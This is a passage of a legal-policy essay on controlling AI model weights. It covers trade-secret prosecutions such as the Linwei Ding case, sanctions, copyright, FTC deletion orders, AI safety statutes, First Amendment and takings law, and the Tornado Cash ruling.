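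Trade-secret law deals with copying directly. The federal criminal statute lists copying, uploading and downloading among the ways to steal a secret, so a theft can occur even if the owner still has everything that was taken. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant meant to benefit someone other than the owner and knew or intended that the theft would harm the owner.

A developer can also sue people who got the weights from the thief, if they knew or had reason to know about the theft. In the earlier example, the software company that honestly bought a stolen copy would not be liable at first, but it could be liable for continuing to use the file after the laboratory told it the file was stolen. In extraordinary cases, a judge can order officers to seize drives containing a secret without first warning the defendant.

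Trade secret protection ends when the secret becomes public. Andrew Bunner was one of many people who posted DeCSS, a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs, on the internet. In 2004 a California appeals court refused to order him to take it down, because by the time the film industry's licensing body sued, the program had spread so widely that it was probably no longer secret. If a developer's weights had been on file-sharing networks for a month, a court could likewise refuse to order them taken down, though the developer could still sue whoever leaked them.

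### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. In May 2022 he began copying confidential files about the company's AI supercomputers. According to the 2024 indictment, he pasted the material into a notes program on his work laptop, saved the notes as PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Meanwhile, he was discussing a senior job with one Chinese technology company, and he later founded another, Zhisuan. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

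The files came to more than 2,000 pages. The secrets the department describes covered Google's own AI chips, its network cards, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine. None of them was a set of weights. Chips are tangible, but someone can take the knowledge of how to design and connect them out of a company as easily as they can take weights.

Ding's lawyer told the jury that Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell the files, as Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reports. The jury could still convict him, because copying with the required intent completes the offense. In January 2026 it found him guilty on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government.

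In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts but upheld the others (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). Ding had applied to a government talent program in Shanghai and written that he would help China build computing infrastructure. Chhabria thought this showed at most "an intent to make money off the Chinese government" (quoted in MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026).

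Each remaining count carried up to ten years in prison. On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one year minus a day, followed by two years of supervision, and ordered him to pay Google nearly $190,000. He also imposed a fine, reported as $2,500 in Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) and as $25,000 in Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). By October Ding was appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

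The prosecution was possible because Ding was in California. According to the indictment, he had booked a one-way flight to Beijing for January 7, 2024, and FBI agents searched his home the day before. If he had left a week earlier, prosecutors with the same evidence might have been able to indict him but not bring him to trial.

### Companies beyond the court's reach

Zhisuan was in China, so the government used sanctions. On October 19, 2026, the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, along with the investment firm MiraclePlus and three entities connected with MiraclePlus, under a law against trade-secret theft that took effect in January 2023. Foley's *What Every Multinational Should Know About … The First Use of Economic Sanctions* dates the first use of this law to February 2026 and explains that lawsuits and prosecutions often fail when the people who benefit are overseas.

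The President must choose at least five penalties from a list for each foreign entity. The list includes freezing property that is in the United States or held by an American (GovInfo). In this case the government chose penalties that do not freeze property. Americans may not buy significant amounts of the five entities' shares or bonds, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). That could hurt a venture-capital firm that wants American investors, but it does not delete any files.

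An older case shows how long a foreign company can delay a trial. Walter Liew, an engineer in California, sold the Chinese state-owned Pangang Group DuPont's secret process for making a white pigment. Prosecutors charged Liew in 2011, and by 2014 he was serving a 15-year sentence. They charged the Pangang companies in 2012. The companies disputed for years whether they had been properly served, because delivering the summons to an American affiliate did not satisfy the rules at the time. They then claimed immunity as arms of a foreign state and lost twice on appeal. The trial began on July 7, 2026. Six days later the Justice Department dropped the case without giving a reason, as Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* recounts.

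### Why copyright adds little

Copyright would help more against leaked weights, since it doesn't end when a work becomes public and it binds people who never knew of a secret. But it probably doesn't cover weights at all. (*Getty v Stability AI* concerned the copyright of photographers whose work went into training, and not any right of the developer.)

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) finds no settled precedent on whether copyright protects model weights, but argues that protection is unlikely because copyright requires a human author. Sousa e Silva (2024), in *Are AI models' weights protected databases?*, considers it harder to overcome the problem that each weight is a number that serves a function and that a developer can't express in any other way. Copyright does protect compiled software, which is also a string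 of numbers that people can't read, but compiled software is a translation of something a programmer wrote.

Sousa e Silva suggests a European alternative, the special right that EU law gives to companies that invest substantially in a database. The right would also cover modified versions that reuse a substantial part of the original. However, the EU's Court of Justice counts only money spent on collecting existing material, not on creating it, and training looks much more like creation. Sousa e Silva replies that training organizes information already present in the data. This argument is ingenious but stretches the word "collecting". Only people and companies based in the EU can hold the right, so neither Anthropic nor Moonshot could claim it.

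Developers therefore rely heavily on contracts. *Shadow Derivatives* argues that standard service agreements now give AI companies exclusive control that copyright law deliberately withholds, and that courts should hesitate before enforcing them. A contract helps against a leak only if the developer can find the customer or employee who broke it.

### Orders to delete a model

A regulator can also make a company destroy weights it had no right to train. In 2021, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer-protection law, did this to Everalbum, the maker of a photo-storage app. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had misled users about face recognition and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. Everalbum had also used customers' photos to build face-recognition technology that it sold to other businesses.

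Under the settlement, Everalbum had 90 days to delete every model or algorithm developed "in whole or in part" with the photos, and to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement. The wording leaves open who owned the models, and it covers later versions too.

In December 2023 the FTC reached a settlement with Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain whose cameras had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. The settlement barred the company from using face recognition for surveillance for five years and required it to delete the images and any models derived from them. Rite Aid also had to tell other companies that had received the images to do the same. In 2024 the FTC likewise required the antivirus company Avast, which had sold records of its users' browsing, to delete the products and algorithms derived from those records.

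All three companies settled, so no judge had to decide how far the FTC's power to order deletion extends. Private lawsuits don't always lead to the deletion of models. When Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books, it promised to destroy the pirated files but not its models.

Deletion orders work best against a company with a business to protect. An American injunction binds the company, its staff, and others who knowingly help it disobey, but not a stranger who downloaded the model the year before. The regulator also has to trust the company's sworn statement of deletion to some extent, since an employee could keep a copy on a drive at home. The company would have trouble selling a product based on that copy without someone noticing, but a person could run the model in private unnoticed.

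### Duties on developers

The newest laws apply before anything has gone wrong. The EU's AI Act covers companies that place a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever they are based. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and protect both the model and the hardware that holds it. A developer outside the EU must appoint a representative there whom officials can contact. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

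California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and puts its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a safety framework that includes how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorized transfer. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and they face fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, imposes similar duties but requires incident reports within 72 hours.

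Kimi K3's main training run took about 1.9 × 10^25 operations by the earlier estimate, so the model would come under the European rules for systemic risk but not California's. The European rules may not cover people who modify a model, because the European Commission's guidelines generally treat them as its developers only if they use more than a third of the original training compute. LMSYS adapted K3 in 12 hours, and would have needed nearly 150,000 chips to reach a third of K3's total in that time.

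These laws do not depend on a theory of property. They also put responsibility on the party that can best prevent a leak, since a developer can limit access and monitor its network. They are much less useful after a leak. Under SB 53, the theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, so a laboratory whose best model is stolen without causing such harm may have nothing to report under that provision. The AI Act lets the European Commission order a developer to withdraw or recall a model. Moonshot could obey by removing K3 from its own pages, but it could not recall the copies on other people's drives.

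### Is publishing weights a form of speech?

Laws about information can conflict with the US First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. If publishing weights is speech, rules on chips may be easier to defend constitutionally than rules on weights.

The leading cases are about encryption. In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, needed a government license to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. A federal appeals court held in 1999 that the license requirement violated the First Amendment, because programmers use source code, the form of a program that people write and read, to exchange ideas. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the dispute ended without a new ruling. Lawfare notes that the opinion has been widely influential even though it has no legal force.

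In *Junger v Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that source code is protected speech. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to publish encryption programs for a course. Officials required a license to export the electronic version of the code but not the tangible one, a printed book. The court accepted that officials could consider what the code did when someone ran it, and sent the case back to a lower court to weigh that concern. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v Corley*, a third court held that DeCSS was speech but still upheld an order against posting it, because the law targeted the program's ability to unlock films.

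*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes from these cases that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms but not weights. Engineers read and discuss algorithms, but nobody discusses a trillion parameters individually. Weights instruct a machine, much like object code (the version of a program that a computer runs).

Weights can't lose protection as speech just because people can't read them, though. Nobody can read the numbers in a music file, and a law against publishing songs as MP3s would plainly restrict speech. A better distinction is that a music file plays the song its author chose, while a model produces answers its developer never saw. Even so, researchers who publish weights for others to study have a reasonable claim to be communicating something.

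The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) argues that the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict open models. *The Open Weight Paradox* goes further, claiming that restrictions on publishing code face strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test. But the courts in *Junger* and *Corley* both applied a more lenient test. Mark and Scher expect that a licensing system for model releases with enough procedural safeguards could survive even if weights are speech. A ban on publishing AI research would be much harder to defend.

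Disclosure requirements are also open to First Amendment challenges, because the amendment limits the government's power to compel speech. xAI has challenged California's AB 2013, which requires AI developers to publish information about their training data. LawAI reports that a federal judge refused to block the law in March 2026 but saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win. The case is on appeal, and a ruling for xAI could encourage challenges to SB 53's requirement to publish frameworks.

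Mark and Scher place hardware outside the First Amendment, but the government can restrict speech by restricting a tangible thing. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on paper and ink because it singled out the press and fell mainly on a few large newspapers. A rule that denied chips to companies whose models criticized the government would surely fail too. An ordinary limit on chip sales looks safe because it applies regardless of what anyone says with the chips.

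*Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) compares rules that make chips monitor their users with the FBI's 2016 demand that Apple help it get into a terrorism suspect's iPhone. Apple objected, arguing in part that forcing it to write software was compelled speech. The FBI then paid someone else to break into the phone, so no court decided the point. Nvidia could raise the same objection to an order to write tracking software for its chips.

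### Raisins and pesticide data

The Constitution also requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. Here, a chip's tangibility helps its owner, not the government.

A price-support program required raisin growers to set aside part of their crop for the government, 47 percent in one year. Marvin and Laura Horne refused, and officials fined them the value of the raisins plus a penalty. In *Horne v Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that physically taking personal property requires compensation, just as taking land does. If Congress made a cloud company hand over 1,000 of its AI chips for public research, the government would have to pay for them. At $300,000 per eight-chip server, they would cost $37.5 million.

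Trade secrets have constitutional protection too, but courts apply a looser test. The chemical company Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency secret test data in order to sell pesticides, and the agency wanted to use and disclose it. In *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court accepted that trade secrets are property that the government can take, but held that whether it had taken them depended on what Monsanto could reasonably expect. Disclosure could be a taking if Monsanto had submitted the data while the law promised confidentiality, but not if it submitted the data after the law changed, knowing that the agency might disclose it.

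A state could therefore require developers to let inspectors test their weights in confidence, and its legal position would be stronger if it announced the rule before the developers trained their models. A law that made them publish closed weights would destroy the trade secret, making it much more vulnerable to a claim. SB 53 avoids most of this risk by allowing companies to remove trade secrets from the documents they publish.

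The difference between chips and weights is smaller in practice, because most chip rules do not take anyone's property. In 1979 the Supreme Court held that a ban on selling eagle feathers was not a taking, even for people who already owned some. An export ban likewise lets owners keep their chips.

### Software that nobody could own

An American court has ruled that the government could not sanction certain software because the software was not property. Tornado Cash is a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain that mixes cryptocurrency from many users, which makes payments hard to trace. North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen money. In 2022 the Treasury sanctioned it under a 1977 emergency-powers law that lets the President block "property" in which a foreigner has an interest, and six users sued.

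In *Van Loon v Department of the Treasury* (2024), a federal appeals court ruled for the plaintiffs. The developers had given up the ability to change or remove the central programs in 2020. After that, nobody could stop anyone else from using them, even with the sanctions in force. The court held that the programs were not property because they could not be owned. A lower court had accepted the Treasury's broader reading. The appeals court acknowledged that the 1977 law was a poor fit for such technology but left it to Congress to update the law. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

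*Van Loon* offers some of the best support in American law for the power claim, the idea that legal power over AI depends on a tangible object. But the ruling covers only one statute, and it found the programs outside that statute because no one could control them, not because they were intangible. The Treasury routinely blocks bank balances, which are also intangible.

Published weights raise a similar problem. According to SiliconANGLE, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said the White House could sanction Chinese laboratories that release open-weight models. Sanctions on Moonshot could freeze its American assets and stop Americans from doing business with it. An American who had already downloaded Moonshot's K3 could argue that the company no longer has any property in that copy. The 1977 law also exempts "informational materials", which might give the user a second defense. Unlike with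 Tornado Cash, people who hold weights can delete their own copies, so Congress could order them to delete the file without calling it property.

Prosecutors also charged the people behind Tornado Cash, but the programs kept running. In August 2025 a jury convicted one of the developers, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, although it could not agree on the two more serious charges.

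### Known companies and unknown holders

Duties on persons and control of chips fail in different places:

| Who has the weights | Duties on persons | Control of chips |
|---|---|---|
| A developer keeping them secret | Can require security and testing before a leak | Can limit the developer's computing power, but does not stop a download |
| An employee caught with a copy | Can punish the copying and recover the drives | Has little effect, since copying needs no AI chips |
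| A domestic company selling access to a leaked model | Can order it to stop and delete its copies | Can limit how many customers it serves |
| An anonymous group with one server | Can do nothing until someone identifies the group | Raises the cost, but rarely prevents use |
| A foreign state | Can sanction its companies, but rarely compels anyone | Slows training and large-scale use |

In the first three cases, duties on persons usually work better. They can restrict a dangerous use without restricting a harmless one on the same hardware, and they still apply if a model becomes small enough to run on a gaming computer.

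The law is harder to apply when nobody knows who has a copy of the weights. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that a ban on dangerous open models could still work through intermediaries. Most people get weights from a site such as Hugging Face and run them on rented servers, and American law can reach the companies that provide both. The argument is persuasive for ordinary businesses, which would then avoid a banned model, but a criminal group that already has the file and one suitable server needs neither a website nor a cloud company. The article treats offshore data centers and foreign companies as the real enforcement problem.

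Investigators may eventually identify such a group through its payments or mistakes, and chip records could help if the group bought a new server. If a foreign state holds the weights, identifying it achieves little. In 2014 the Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers with hacking into American companies to steal trade secrets, and none of them has stood trial. An army that stole a model could run it on chips it already had, and no court order would stop it. Limits on new chips would at least restrict how many copies it could run at once.
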